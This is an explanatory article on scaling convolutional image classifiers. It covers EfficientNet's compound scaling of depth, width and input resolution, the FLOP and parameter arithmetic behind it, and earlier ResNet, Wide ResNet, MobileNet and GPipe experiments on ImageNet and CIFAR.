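# Scaling depth, width and input resolution together in convolutional networks: EfficientNet and the levelling-off of gains from model size

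## Convolutional networks, three ways to enlarge them, and what each costs

EfficientNet is a family of neural networks that classify photographs. Tan and Le (2019) introduced it along with a rule for enlarging such networks. A designer can add layers (depth), add channels to each layer (width) or use larger input images (resolution). Tan and Le found that accuracy gains soon level off when only one of these is increased, and that increasing all three in fixed proportion gives better accuracy for the same amount of computation. Later researchers disputed the proportions and asked how much of the levelling-off comes from enlarging the three unevenly, and how much from training every network on the same fixed set of images.

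Most of that argument is about the resources a convolutional network uses, which we can calculate in a few lines of arithmetic once we have named the network's parts.

### What a convolutional layer does

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer has a much smaller grid, called the kernel, which is often 3×3. The computer lays the kernel over one patch of the image, multiplies each kernel number by the image number beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into an output grid. Then it moves the kernel along by one pixel and repeats the process.

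The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A 3×3 image holds the numbers 0 to 8, row by row, and a 2×2 kernel holds 0 and 1 above 2 and 3. With the kernel at the top left of the image, the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43, so the output is a 2×2 grid. In a convolutional network, the kernel's numbers are parameters set by training.

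A convolutional layer needs very few parameters because it uses the same kernel at every position. Connecting every pixel of a 1000×1000 image to every cell of an equally large output would take 10¹² parameters, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But each number in a convolutional layer's output depends only on a small patch of its input. Stacking layers enlarges the patch. Applying a second 2×2 kernel to the 2×2 output above produces a single number that depends on all nine original pixels. Those nine pixels are its receptive field, which grows as the network gets deeper.

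A colour image has three grids, one each for red, green and blue, and each grid is a channel. Layers inside a network typically have dozens or hundreds of channels, also known as feature maps. To produce one output channel, the layer applies a separate kernel to every input channel and adds the results. A layer with 64 channels in and 64 out therefore holds 64×64 kernels. (A simple nonlinear function usually follows each convolution; without it, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single one.)

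Convolution without padding trims the edges of a map, so designers usually pad the border with zeros to keep the size constant. At a few points they shrink the map by moving the kernel two pixels at a time or by pooling, which replaces each small window with its maximum or average. These points divide the network into stages, and the layers within a stage are similar and share a map size and a number of channels. In Tan and Le's illustration of a typical network, a 224×224 image with 3 channels becomes a 7×7 map with 512 channels. The last part of the network turns that map into one score per category.

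Depth is the number of layers, width is the number of channels in each layer, and resolution is the side length of the square input image in pixels. Tan and Le enlarge every stage by the same factors. A depth factor d = 2 turns a stage of three layers into one of six, and a width factor w = 2 gives each layer twice as many channels. A resolution factor r = 2 increases the image's side from 224 to 448 pixels, which doubles the side of every feature map.

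### ImageNet, errors and training

Nearly all the measurements in this field come from ImageNet, which holds over 14 million labelled images in more than 20,000 categories, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for AI systems. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest that began in 2010 and that more than fifty institutions had entered. The subset relevant here is the one used for the contest's standard task, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) rounds the training set to 1.3 million and lists another 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for testing.

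Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among the five highest-scoring. On 50,000 validation images, one percentage point of top-1 error is 500 images, so a gap of 0.2 points between two networks is a difference of 100 images.

Since 2017 most papers have reported accuracy on the validation images, because the organisers withhold the labels of the test images. This accuracy could be misleadingly high if a network's designers had tuned it on the same images. To avoid this, Tan and Le set aside 25,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training. They also submitted their predictions for the test images, and validation and test top-1 accuracy differed by at most 0.13 percentage points for all eight of their networks.

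Training adjusts the parameters step by step to bring the network's scores closer to the right labels. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch. Because training uses each image many times, a network can overfit, meaning that it fits the peculiarities of those images. The usual sign is a low error on the training images but a much higher one on images held back from training. Large networks have ample capacity to overfit. B7, the biggest EfficientNet in the 2019 paper, has 66 million parameters, or about 55 for every training image.

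Regularisation refers to measures against overfitting. Dropout, for example, sets a random fraction of a layer's values to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. Data augmentation, which shifts, shears or recolours the training images at random, has a similar effect. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) lengthened the training of ResNet-200, a 200-layer network, from 90 epochs to 350. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.8%, which they attributed to overfitting, and longer training helped only after they added more regularisation. The final error therefore depends on the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the number of epochs, the augmentation and the regularisation. Together these make up the training recipe, and a comparison between two networks means little if their recipes differ.

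### The cost of a layer and of a stage

Take a layer with a k×k kernel, w channels in, w channels out and a map of r×r positions. (Here w and r are plain counts rather than factors.) Computing one output number means going over a k×k patch in each of the w input channels, which takes k²w multiplications, each followed by an addition. The layer has w output channels with r² positions each, so it produces wr² numbers. Multiplying the two gives the computation for one image:

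FLOPs = k²w · wr² = k²w²r²

FLOPs stands for floating-point operations, and one FLOP in this formula is a multiplication and its addition. The parameters are the kernel entries. Each pair of input and output channels has its own k×k kernel, so the layer has k²w² parameters, ignoring one small constant per channel. This number doesn't depend on the map size r, because the layer uses the same kernels at every position.

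*Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (Dollár, Singh and Girshick, 2021) adds a third quantity, activations, the number of values that the convolutional layers output. For one layer, this is wr². Activations roughly indicate memory traffic, and on graphics processors they correlate with running time more closely than FLOPs do.

With k fixed, a stage of d such layers has FLOPs proportional to d·w²·r², parameters proportional to d·w² and activations proportional to d·w·r². If every stage grows by the same factors, the whole network scales in the same way, and d, w and r can stand for the scaling factors themselves. Doubling the depth doubles the computation, while doubling the width or the resolution quadruples it.

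For a concrete layer, let the kernel be 3×3, with 64 channels and a 56×56 map. The parameters number 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864. Each is used at 3,136 positions, which makes about 116 million FLOPs, and the output holds 64 × 3,136 = 200,704 activations. Here is what happens when this layer grows:

| | Parameters | FLOPs | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 64 channels, 56×56 map | 36,864 | 116 million | 200,704 |
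| Width doubled to 128 channels | 147,456 | 462 million | 401,408 |
| Resolution doubled to a 112×112 map | 36,864 | 462 million | 802,816 |
| Depth quadrupled to four layers | 147,456 | 462 million | 802,816 |
| Width and resolution both doubled | 147,456 | 1,850 million | 1,605,632 |

The networks in the three middle rows use the same number of FLOPs but differ in parameters and activations. Higher resolution adds no parameters, because the same kernels pass over a finer image. Extra width multiplies the parameters by four but the activations only by two, while extra depth multiplies both by four. Most of the scaling literature compares networks at equal FLOPs, which leaves these differences uncontrolled.

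Real networks follow the formula fairly well. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network often used as a baseline, needs 4.1 billion FLOPs by Tan and Le's count. Quadrupling its depth raises that to 16.2 billion, and doubling its resolution raises it to 16.4 billion, both close to the fourfold increase the formula predicts. Doubling its width raises it to only 14.7 billion, partly because the first layer's input always has three colour channels, however wide the rest of the network is.

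EfficientNet's building blocks contain depthwise convolutions, which are an exception to the rule that FLOPs grow with the square of the width. A depthwise layer applies one kernel to each channel and does not sum across channels, so it takes k²wr² FLOPs, and doubling the width only doubles that number. A depthwise version of the layer above would need 1.8 million FLOPs instead of 116 million, while still producing 200,704 activations. The blocks also contain 1×1 convolutions, which combine channels and whose FLOPs grow with w², so the d·w²·r² rule remains a reasonable approximation for the whole network.

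### Two ways of counting FLOPs

Published FLOP counts for the same network can differ by a factor of two. According to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021), this is because hardware manufacturers count a multiply-add as two operations, whereas computer-vision papers usually count it as one. The paper follows the manufacturers, so it lists EfficientNet-B1 at 1.40 billion FLOPs, while Tan and Le list it at 0.70 billion. *CanViT* (2026), though a vision paper, also counts a multiply-add as two operations.

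The largest EfficientNets show the same gap. Tan and Le report 19 billion FLOPs for B6 and 37 billion for B7, while Bello and colleagues report 38 billion and 74 billion. The networks are the same in both papers, and the doubling is what the other convention would produce. Mixing the two sets of figures leads to mistaken comparisons. Bello and colleagues list a rival network, ResNet-RS-420, at 128 billion FLOPs, which is 1.7 times their own figure for B7 but 3.5 times Tan and Le's.

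The all-capitals abbreviation "FLOPS" is ambiguous. Desislavov and colleagues use it only for operations per second, a measure of hardware speed, but many vision papers, including Tan and Le's, also use it for the number of operations.

### Power laws and plateaus

When researchers plot error against size, they usually try to fit one of two curves. In a power law, error falls in proportion to a fixed power of size:

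E = a / Nᵇ

Here E is the error, N is the size (parameters, say, or FLOPs), and a and b are positive constants. A saturating power law adds a third constant:

E = c + a / Nᵇ

The constant c is the plateau, the error that would remain if N grew without limit while everything else stayed fixed. Its meaning depends on what is held fixed, so a plateau in depth at fixed width is a different claim from a plateau in overall size with a fixed set of training images.

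Suppose b = 0.5, so that quadrupling the size halves the part of the error that can shrink. Let both curves start at 40% error, with a plateau of 15% in the saturating case:

| Size | Power law | Saturating power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 27.5% |
| 16 | 10% | 21.3% |
| 64 | 5% | 18.1% |
| 256 | 2.5% | 16.6% |

Both curves flatten on ordinary axes. Even under the pure power law, the first quadrupling removes 20 percentage points of error and the fourth removes only 2.5, so diminishing gains alone are not evidence of a plateau.

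The two laws look different on logarithmic axes. Taking logarithms of the pure law gives log E = log a − b·log N, a straight line with slope −b. In the table, each quadrupling of N multiplies the pure law's error by 0.5. For the saturating law, the multiplier rises towards 1 (0.69, 0.77, 0.85, 0.91), so the line flattens. Subtracting c from every error would make it straight again, but in practice c is unknown, and researchers have to estimate it from the same data.

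That estimate is unreliable when the sizes cover a narrow range. With measurements only at sizes 1 and 4 on the saturating curve, a pure power law with b ≈ 0.27 would fit both points exactly. It would predict an error of 8.9% at size 256, but the true value is 16.6%.

Bello and colleagues plotted error against FLOPs for ResNets trained on ImageNet, with depths from 26 to 400 layers, widths from a quarter of the standard to twice it, and images from 128 to 448 pixels a side. The smaller networks lay close to a straight line, but the trend broke among the larger ones, where networks with equal FLOPs differed widely in error. A plateau in the gains from model size would produce a bend like that, but we can't identify the cause from the plot alone. The training set stayed the same while the networks grew, and some networks had a much less balanced mix of depth, width and resolution than others.

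## 2012 to early 2019: enlarging one dimension at a time

A convolutional network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and over the next seven years accuracy rose as networks grew. Tan and Le give three examples. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had 6.8 million parameters and 74.8% top-1 accuracy. SENet, the 2017 winner, had 145 million parameters and 82.7% accuracy. A network trained with Google's GPipe software had 557 million parameters and 84.3% accuracy. From GoogLeNet to SENet, the number of parameters grew 21-fold and accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points, while from SENet to the GPipe network, the number of parameters grew almost fourfold and accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

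These networks also differ in layer design and training recipe, so we can't use these figures to isolate the effect of size. Experiments that enlarge one design along a single dimension are more useful, and researchers ran several between 2015 and 2018.

### Depth: from 18 to 200 layers on ImageNet

By 2015 the leading networks had 16 to 30 layers, and simply stacking more layers made them worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained two "plain" networks, ordinary stacks of convolutional layers, on ImageNet. The 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.94%, and the 34-layer network had 28.54%. The deeper network also had a higher error on the training images, so overfitting can't explain the difference. The 34-layer network could have matched the 18-layer one by copying its layers and passing their output through the extra layers unchanged,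 but training failed to find a solution that good.

Their remedy was the skip connection. Where a plain group of layers turns its input x into F(x), a residual block outputs F(x) + x. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push F towards zero, which is easier than learning kernels that copy the input. The addition needs no parameters and almost no computation. Networks built from such blocks are called ResNets, and with them the extra depth paid off:

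| Network | FLOPs | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 18 layers | 1.8 billion | 27.94% |
| Plain, 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 28.54% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.8 billion | 27.88% |
| ResNet-34 | 3.6 billion | 25.03% |
| ResNet-50 | 3.8 billion | 22.85% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.6 billion | 21.75% |
| ResNet-152 | 11.3 billion | 21.43% |

(These errors come from averaging the network's scores over ten crops of each image, so they are a little lower than single-crop errors for the same networks.)

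ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 use three-layer blocks, while ResNet-34 uses two-layer blocks, so only the last three rows isolate depth. Going from 50 to 101 layers doubles the FLOPs and multiplies the error by 0.95. Going from 101 to 152 multiplies it by 0.985, or about 0.97 per doubling of FLOPs. A pure power law would give the same multiplier for every doubling, so the gains were already shrinking faster than that. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only three networks, and the last two differ by 160 errors on 50,000 images.

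He, Zhang and colleagues found in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) that increasing ResNet's depth from 152 to 200 layers raised its error from 21.3% to 21.8% on 320-pixel crops. ResNet-200 had a lower training error, so they attributed the result to overfitting.

### Past 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10

The thousand-layer experiments used CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes. He and colleagues got a test error of 8.75% with 20 layers, 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110, but the error rose to 7.93% with 1,202 layers. The 1,202-layer network had 19.4 million parameters, or 388 per training image. Its training error was below 0.1%, similar to that of the 110-layer network, so overfitting again looked like the obvious explanation.

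*Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) describes a training method that skips a random set of residual blocks at each step. The chance of keeping a block falls linearly from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, so a network with 54 blocks trains with about 40 on average. All the blocks are active at test time. The method regularises the network, but it also strengthens the signal that reaches the early layers during training, so it could help against either overfitting or poor optimisation.

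The other result concerns the skip connection itself. The 2015 design applied a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, after each addition, which altered the signal on the skip path at every block. He and colleagues moved it inside the F branch (a "pre-activation" block). The skip path is then clean, and the input to a later block L is the input to an earlier block l plus everything added in between:

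x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1})

Training works by sending a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes, backwards through the network. Writing E for the loss, the formula above gives

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_l [F(x_l) + … + F(x_{L−1})])

The 1 means that part of the gradient reaches every block at full strength. If each skip path instead multiplied its signal by λ, the 1 would become λ raised to the number of blocks. For λ = 0.5 and the 54 blocks of a 110-layer network, that is about 6×10⁻¹⁷. When He and colleagues halved the skip path in such a network, training failed. When they halved the F branch as well, the network trained, but its error was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the unmodified network.

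Here is what the various designs and training methods did on CIFAR-10:

| Design and training | Shallower network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet, 2015 | 110 layers: 6.43% | 1,202 layers: 7.93% |
| Original ResNet, trained for longer | 110 layers: 6.41% | 1,202 layers: 6.67% |
| The same with stochastic depth | 110 layers: 5.25% | 1,202 layers: 4.91% |
| Original ResNet, three-layer blocks | 164 layers: 5.93% | 1,001 layers: 7.61% |
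| Pre-activation, three-layer blocks | 164 layers: 5.46% | 1,001 layers: 4.92% |

A thousand layers can help or hurt, depending on the training method and the placement of one simple function. The rise in error in the original experiment was therefore not caused by a limit on depth itself. The gains are still small relative to the number of layers added. Error falls by 0.34 points with eleven times as many layers in the third row, and by 0.54 points with six times as many in the last.

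Poor optimisation and overfitting probably both limited very deep networks, though not the same ones. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) reports that the original ResNet design had a worse training loss at 1,001 layers than at 164, and did not begin to converge at 2,000 or 3,002 layers, which is an optimisation problem. But the 1,202-layer network from 2015, built from two-layer blocks, fitted its training images almost perfectly, which suggests overfitting. Stochastic depth, which helped very deep networks on CIFAR, does not carry over directly to ImageNet, where ResNet-152 had an error of 21.98% with it and 21.78% without it after 120 epochs.

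Tan and Le illustrate the diminishing return from depth by saying that "ResNet-1000" has similar accuracy to ResNet-101, but they name no dataset and cite no measurement. ResNet-101 is an ImageNet network, whereas the thousand-layer networks in the table are all CIFAR networks, and He and colleagues went no deeper than 200 layers on ImageNet. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, set up a 1,000-layer ResNet for ImageNet, but only to show that they could cut its training memory from 48 to 7 gigabytes. The remark is therefore most likely based on CIFAR, where thousand-layer networks range from clearly worse to clearly better than shallower ones. Tan and Le's own measurements of depth on ImageNet are better evidence for their point.

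### Residual networks as ensembles

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed another way to understand the small returns. The signal can pass through each residual block or skip it, so three blocks give 2³ = 8 routes from input to output, and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Most routes pass through about half the blocks. On this view a ResNet resembles an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, and ensembles usually gain less from each additional member.

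In tests on trained networks, removing any one layer from a plain 15-layer network reduced it to guessing. Removing one block from a 110-layer ResNet usually made no noticeable difference, and removing more raised the error gradually. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) builds on this tolerance, using stochastic depth to train networks that can skip layers after deployment.

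Veit and colleagues also found that the gradient a route carries falls roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it. A typical route through their 54-block network passes through 27 blocks, but nearly all the gradient came from routes of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all routes. They then trained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which kept the routes short. The error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference within the noise.

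If this is right, extra blocks mostly create long routes that contribute little to training, and the gains from adding them should shrink. But the experiment doesn't show that a network with only 23 blocks would do as well. The stochastic-depth results suggest it would not, since a 1,202-layer network beat a 110-layer one when both trained mostly on shortened routes.

In *The Effective Depth Paradox*, Fischer and Pitts (2026) quantified the ensemble view by defining effective depth as the average number of layers along a route from input to output. In a plain network, which has only one route, this equals nominal depth, the usual layer count. For a ResNet, they average the lengths of the shortest and longest routes, which gives ResNet-50 an effective depth of 26.

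Fischer and Pitts trained four plain VGG networks (11 to 19 layers), three ResNets (18 to 50 layers) and GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 pixels, using one recipe and five random seeds. VGG accuracy rose only from 71.5% to 71.8% between 16 and 19 layers, while ResNet accuracy rose with depth from 69.8% to 73.2% to 76.1%. Accuracy correlated almost equally with nominal depth (0.94) and effective depth (0.93), and they acknowledge that eight networks are too few to separate the two.

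A bigger problem is that these accuracies are implausibly low for CIFAR-10, on which the 20-layer ResNet from 2015 reached 91.25%. But they are within 0.2 points of the ImageNet accuracies that *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) reported for the same three ResNets. The parameter counts also match the ImageNet versions, although replacing 1,000 output classes with ten should remove about 2 million parameters from ResNet-50. Until someone explains this, the numbers deserve little weight. Even if they are correct, the study covers one small dataset, stops at 50 layers and leaves width and resolution out of its measure of depth, so it can't settle why much deeper ResNets gain so little.

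### Width: fewer layers with more channels

Zagoruyko and Komodakis saw a drawback in skip connections: because the gradient can bypass any block, nothing forces a given block to learn much. They expected fewer, wider blocks to make better use of the same parameters. Their factor k multiplies the number of channels in the residual blocks, with k = 1 for the original ResNet:

| Layers | k | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
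|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.6 million | 6.85% | 30.89% |
| 40 | 2 | 2.2 million | 5.33% | 26.04% |
| 40 | 4 | 8.9 million | 4.97% | 22.89% |
| 40 | 8 | 35.7 million | 4.66% | not reported |
| 28 | 10 | 36.5 million | 4.17% | 20.50% |
| 22 | 8 | 17.2 million | 4.38% | 21.22% |
| 16 | 8 | 11.0 million | 4.81% | 22.07% |

(CIFAR-100 is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

The gains from width also level off. With depth fixed at 40 layers, the first doubling of width removed 1.52 points of CIFAR-10 error, the second 0.36 and the third 0.31. Adding depth didn't always help either. With a widening factor of k = 8, going from 16 to 22 layers reduced the error, but the 40-layer network did worse than the 22-layer one despite having twice the parameters. At about 36 million parameters, 28 layers with k = 10 beat 40 layers with k = 8 by half a point. So by 2016 there were signs that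 a network's proportions matter as well as its size.

The paper's best-known comparison is between wide and very deep networks. A 40-layer network with k = 4 and 8.9 million parameters had an error of 4.53%, against 4.92% for the 1,001-layer pre-activation ResNet with 10.2 million. This accuracy gap is unreliable, since the deep network reached 4.64% when trained with smaller batches, and a change in image preprocessing alone had lowered the wide network's error from 4.97% to 4.53%. The wide network's speed advantage is more reliable. It trained eight times faster, because a graphics processor can compute the channels of a layer in parallel but has to compute the layers one after another.

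The evidence for width is weaker on ImageNet. Tripling the width of ResNet-18 cut its single-crop error from 30.4% to 24.06% but raised its parameter count from 11.7 to 101.8 million. Zagoruyko and Komodakis conclude that networks with comparable parameter counts do about equally well whatever their depth, though their results somewhat favour depth. ResNet-34 at double width had 23.39% error with 86.0 million parameters, beating the tripled ResNet-18 with fewer parameters, and ResNet-34 also had lower error in the two similar comparisons between smaller networks.

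A ResNet-50 with its inner width doubled had an error of 21.9%, slightly lower than ResNet-152's 22.16%, and took about a fifth less time per batch. A 200-layer network reached 21.66% but took 1.7 times as long as the widened ResNet-50.

### Width and resolution: MobileNet's two multipliers

Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, had the opposite aim, which was to shrink a network until it could run on a phone. Their layers pair a depthwise convolution with a 1×1 convolution. One number, α, multiplies the channels of every layer, and another, ρ, multiplies the resolution. For a layer with w channels in and out, a k×k kernel and an r×r map, this gives

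FLOPs = k²·αw·(ρr)² + (αw)²·(ρr)²

The 1×1 convolutions, the second term, account for 95% of the network's computation, so the total is roughly proportional to α²ρ². Howard and colleagues trained each version from scratch on ImageNet:

| Version | FLOPs | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, 224 pixels | 569 million | 4.2 million | 70.6% |
| Width × 0.75 | 325 million | 2.6 million | 68.4% |
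| Width × 0.5 | 149 million | 1.3 million | 63.7% |
| Width × 0.25 | 41 million | 0.5 million | 50.6% |
| 192 pixels | 418 million | 4.2 million | 69.1% |
| 160 pixels | 290 million | 4.2 million | 67.2% |
| 128 pixels | 186 million | 4.2 million | 64.4% |
| Five layers removed | 307 million | 2.9 million | 65.3% |

Three of these versions use around 300 million FLOPs, which allows a rough comparison of the three dimensions. The thinner network reached 68.4% accuracy, the one with smaller images 67.2% and the shallower one 65.3%. Removing layers lowered accuracy most, but Howard and colleagues took all five from a single stage, whereas a depth factor would reduce depth evenly across the stages.

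In the table, as width grows from a quarter to full, each doubling of FLOPs multiplies the error by about 0.85, then 0.88, then 0.91, so the gains flatten faster than they would under a power law. Overfitting is an unlikely cause. The largest version has fewer than four parameters per training image, and Howard and colleagues used less regularisation than usual because small networks overfit less. As resolution grows, the multiplier stays close to 0.89, but FLOPs change only threefold, which is too narrow a range to rule out a plateau.

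"MobileNets" reported results for all 16 combinations of four widths and four resolutions. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation, except for a sharp drop at quarter width. A phone developer could choose among these models, but had no formula for dividing a given amount of computation between width and resolution.

### Resolution: from 224 to 480 pixels

Early ImageNet networks mostly used 224-pixel images. According to Tan and Le, later designs moved to 299 and then 331 pixels, and the largest network of early 2019 used 480. The same network needs about 1.8, 2.2 and 4.6 times as many FLOPs at these three sizes as it does at 224 pixels.

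Kaiming He and colleagues took a ResNet-152 trained on 224-pixel crops and tested it on 320-pixel crops. Its error fell from 23.0% to 21.3% with no further training, a larger gain than the 1.4 points from tripling the depth from 50 to 152 layers. However, part of the gain came from correcting a mismatch in object size. Many training images had been enlarged before cropping, so objects looked smaller in the standard 224-pixel test than in training.

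Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) introduced the 480-pixel network in *GPipe*. They increased the width and image size of AmoebaNet, an existing image classifier, and the resulting network had 557 million parameters. It was too large for the memory of one accelerator (a chip for training neural networks). Without GPipe, an 8-gigabyte accelerator could train an AmoebaNet of at most 82 million parameters, even on 224-pixel images.

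GPipe splits a network's layers into consecutive groups and puts each group on its own accelerator. It cuts every batch of images into small pieces so that the accelerators can work on different pieces at the same time. To save memory, each accelerator stores only the values at the edges of its group and recomputes the rest when computing gradients.

Huang and colleagues spread the network over four such groups and reached 84.4% top-1 accuracy (Tan and Le cite 84.3%), compared with a previous best of 83.9% without extra training data. They had enlarged width and resolution together, but they gave no rule for the proportions and did not compare other ways of using the same amount of computation. Tan and Le, who aimed to beat this network, argued that hardware memory had become the limit and that further gains would have to come from efficiency.

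## May 2019: EfficientNet's measurements and its scaling rule

To get more accuracy out of a given amount of hardware, Tan and Le treated the enlargement of a network as an optimisation problem. A designer starts from a small baseline network and looks for the depth factor d, width factor w and resolution factor r that

maximise Accuracy(N(d, w, r))

subject to Memory(N) ≤ target memory and FLOPs(N) ≤ target FLOPs

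Here N(d, w, r) is the baseline enlarged by these factors.

Two restrictions make the problem smaller. The layer types stay as they are in the baseline, so a stage with 5×5 kernels keeps them at every size, and all stages grow by the same three factors. Tan and Le's baseline has seven stages of repeated blocks, so choosing a depth and width for each stage, plus the image size, would give fifteen unknowns instead of three. However, the restrictions rule out networks that grow mainly in the middle stages, for example, even if they would be more accurate.

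Even three unknowns are hard to optimise, because each trial requires training a network on ImageNet and the best value of each factor depends on the other two and on the budget. Tan and Le say this difficulty is why earlier designers mostly enlarged one dimension at a time.

### The baseline network B0

Tan and Le found their baseline, EfficientNet-B0, by neural architecture search, in which a program proposes network designs, tests them and gradually learns to propose better ones. They adapted the method from Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), who in *MnasNet* had searched for networks that run fast on phones. That search scored each design m by

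score(m) = accuracy(m) × [latency(m) / T]^(−0.07)

where latency is the time a Pixel phone needs to process one image and T is the target time. The exponent comes from a rule of thumb. Tan, Chen and colleagues had noticed that doubling the latency usually raises accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, and they wanted two such designs to get the same score. This requires 1.05 × 2^b = 1, so b = −log 1.05 / log 2 ≈ −0.07.

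For B0, Tan and Le replaced latency with FLOPs in the search score because they had no particular device in mind. They set the target, T, to 400 million FLOPs. A design with 75% accuracy at 400 million FLOPs then scores about the same as one with 78.7% accuracy at 800 million.

The program chose a layer type, a kernel size (3×3 or 5×5) and a few other options for each stage. It could also add or remove one layer per stage and change the number of channels by a quarter, relative to an existing phone network called MobileNetV2. *MnasNet* gives a typical case of five stages with 432 options each, which makes about 10¹³ possible designs. Its search sampled around 8,000 of them, trained each for five epochs on ImageNet and took 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. B0 comes from the same search space, so the search had already adjusted the balance between depth and width, within narrow limits,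 before scaling began.

This is the network it produced:

| Stage | Layer type | Side of input map | Output channels | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary 3×3 convolution | 224 | 32 | 1 |
| 2 | Inverted bottleneck, 3×3, no expansion | 112 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | Inverted bottleneck, 3×3 | 112 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | Inverted bottleneck, 5×5 | 56 | 40 | 2 |
| 5 | Inverted bottleneck, 3×3 | 28 | 80 | 3 |
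| 6 | Inverted bottleneck, 5×5 | 14 | 112 | 3 |
| 7 | Inverted bottleneck, 5×5 | 14 | 192 | 4 |
| 8 | Inverted bottleneck, 3×3 | 7 | 320 | 1 |
| 9 | 1×1 convolution, pooling, classifier | 7 | 1,280 | 1 |

B0 has 5.3 million parameters and needs 0.39 billion FLOPs. Tan and Le count 18 layers by treating each block as one, although most blocks contain three convolutions.

*MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) introduced the inverted bottleneck. In a stage 5 block with 80 channels in and out and a 14×14 map, a 1×1 convolution first expands the 80 channels to 480. A depthwise convolution then filters each of the 480 channels separately, and a second 1×1 convolution reduces them to 80. A skip connection adds the block's input to its output. The three-layer blocks in ResNet-50 are instead narrow in the middle, and their skip connections join the wide ends.

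The last convolution in the block has no nonlinear function after it. A ReLU destroys information by replacing negative values with zero. In a layer with many channels, other channels may still carry that information, but in a narrow layer it is more likely to be lost. Sandler and colleagues found that adding a nonlinear function there lowered accuracy by several percent.

EfficientNet's blocks also contain a component called squeeze-and-excitation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*. In the stage 5 block it comes after the depthwise convolution. The network averages each of the 480 channels over all 196 positions (the squeeze). One small layer reduces these averages to 20 numbers, and another expands those into 480 weights between 0 and 1 (the excitation). The network then multiplies each channel by its weight. The weights can therefore turn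 a channel up or down according to what the whole image contains.

The two small layers need 19,200 multiplications, about 0.1% of the block's computation, but they increase its parameter count by almost a quarter. Hu and colleagues found that adding such layers to ResNet-50 increased FLOPs by only 0.26% but made a training step take 10% longer.

### Why FLOPs still grow roughly as the square of the width

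In these blocks the two 1×1 convolutions far outweigh the depthwise one, which is why the d·w²·r² rule still roughly holds. To see by how much, let w be the number of channels at both ends of the block, t the expansion (6 in most of B0), k the kernel size and r the side of the map, all as plain counts. The cost formula of Sandler and colleagues then becomes

FLOPs = r² · tw · (w + k² + w) = 2t·w²·r² + t·k²·w·r²

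The first term gives the FLOPs for the two 1×1 convolutions, and the second gives those for the depthwise convolution. For the stage 5 block, they are 15.1 million and 0.8 million. Doubling w multiplies the first term by four and the second by two, so the total grows 3.9-fold.

Depthwise convolutions account for a larger share of the FLOPs where the kernel is 5×5 or there are few channels. B0's layers total about 385 million FLOPs, with 88% in the 1×1 convolutions and 9% in the depthwise ones. Doubling B0's width should therefore multiply its FLOPs by about 3.8. Tan and Le report a similar increase for MobileNetV2, which uses the same kind of block, from 0.3 to 1.1 billion FLOPs when its width was doubled.

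### Single-dimension sweeps and the case for balance

Starting from B0, Tan and Le trained three series of networks, each enlarged in only one dimension. The resolution series went up to 560 pixels (r = 2.5), which takes about six times B0's FLOPs. Accuracy rose in all three series, but the gains flattened quickly once it reached about 80%, roughly three percentage points above B0. Their first observation is that enlarging any one dimension improves accuracy, but by less as the network grows.

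Tan and Le use the word "saturate", but they fitted no curve to these points and did not estimate a plateau. The series show diminishing gains, which even a pure power law would produce. Because the training images were the same throughout, the series don't show whether accuracy would have kept rising with a larger dataset.

They next varied the width of B0 as before, then repeated the sweep on networks that were already deeper and took larger images. The deeper, higher-resolution network reached much better accuracy at the same FLOPs, while the original one levelled off early, so the effect of width depends on depth and resolution. Their second observation is that getting the best accuracy for the computation requires balancing all three dimensions.

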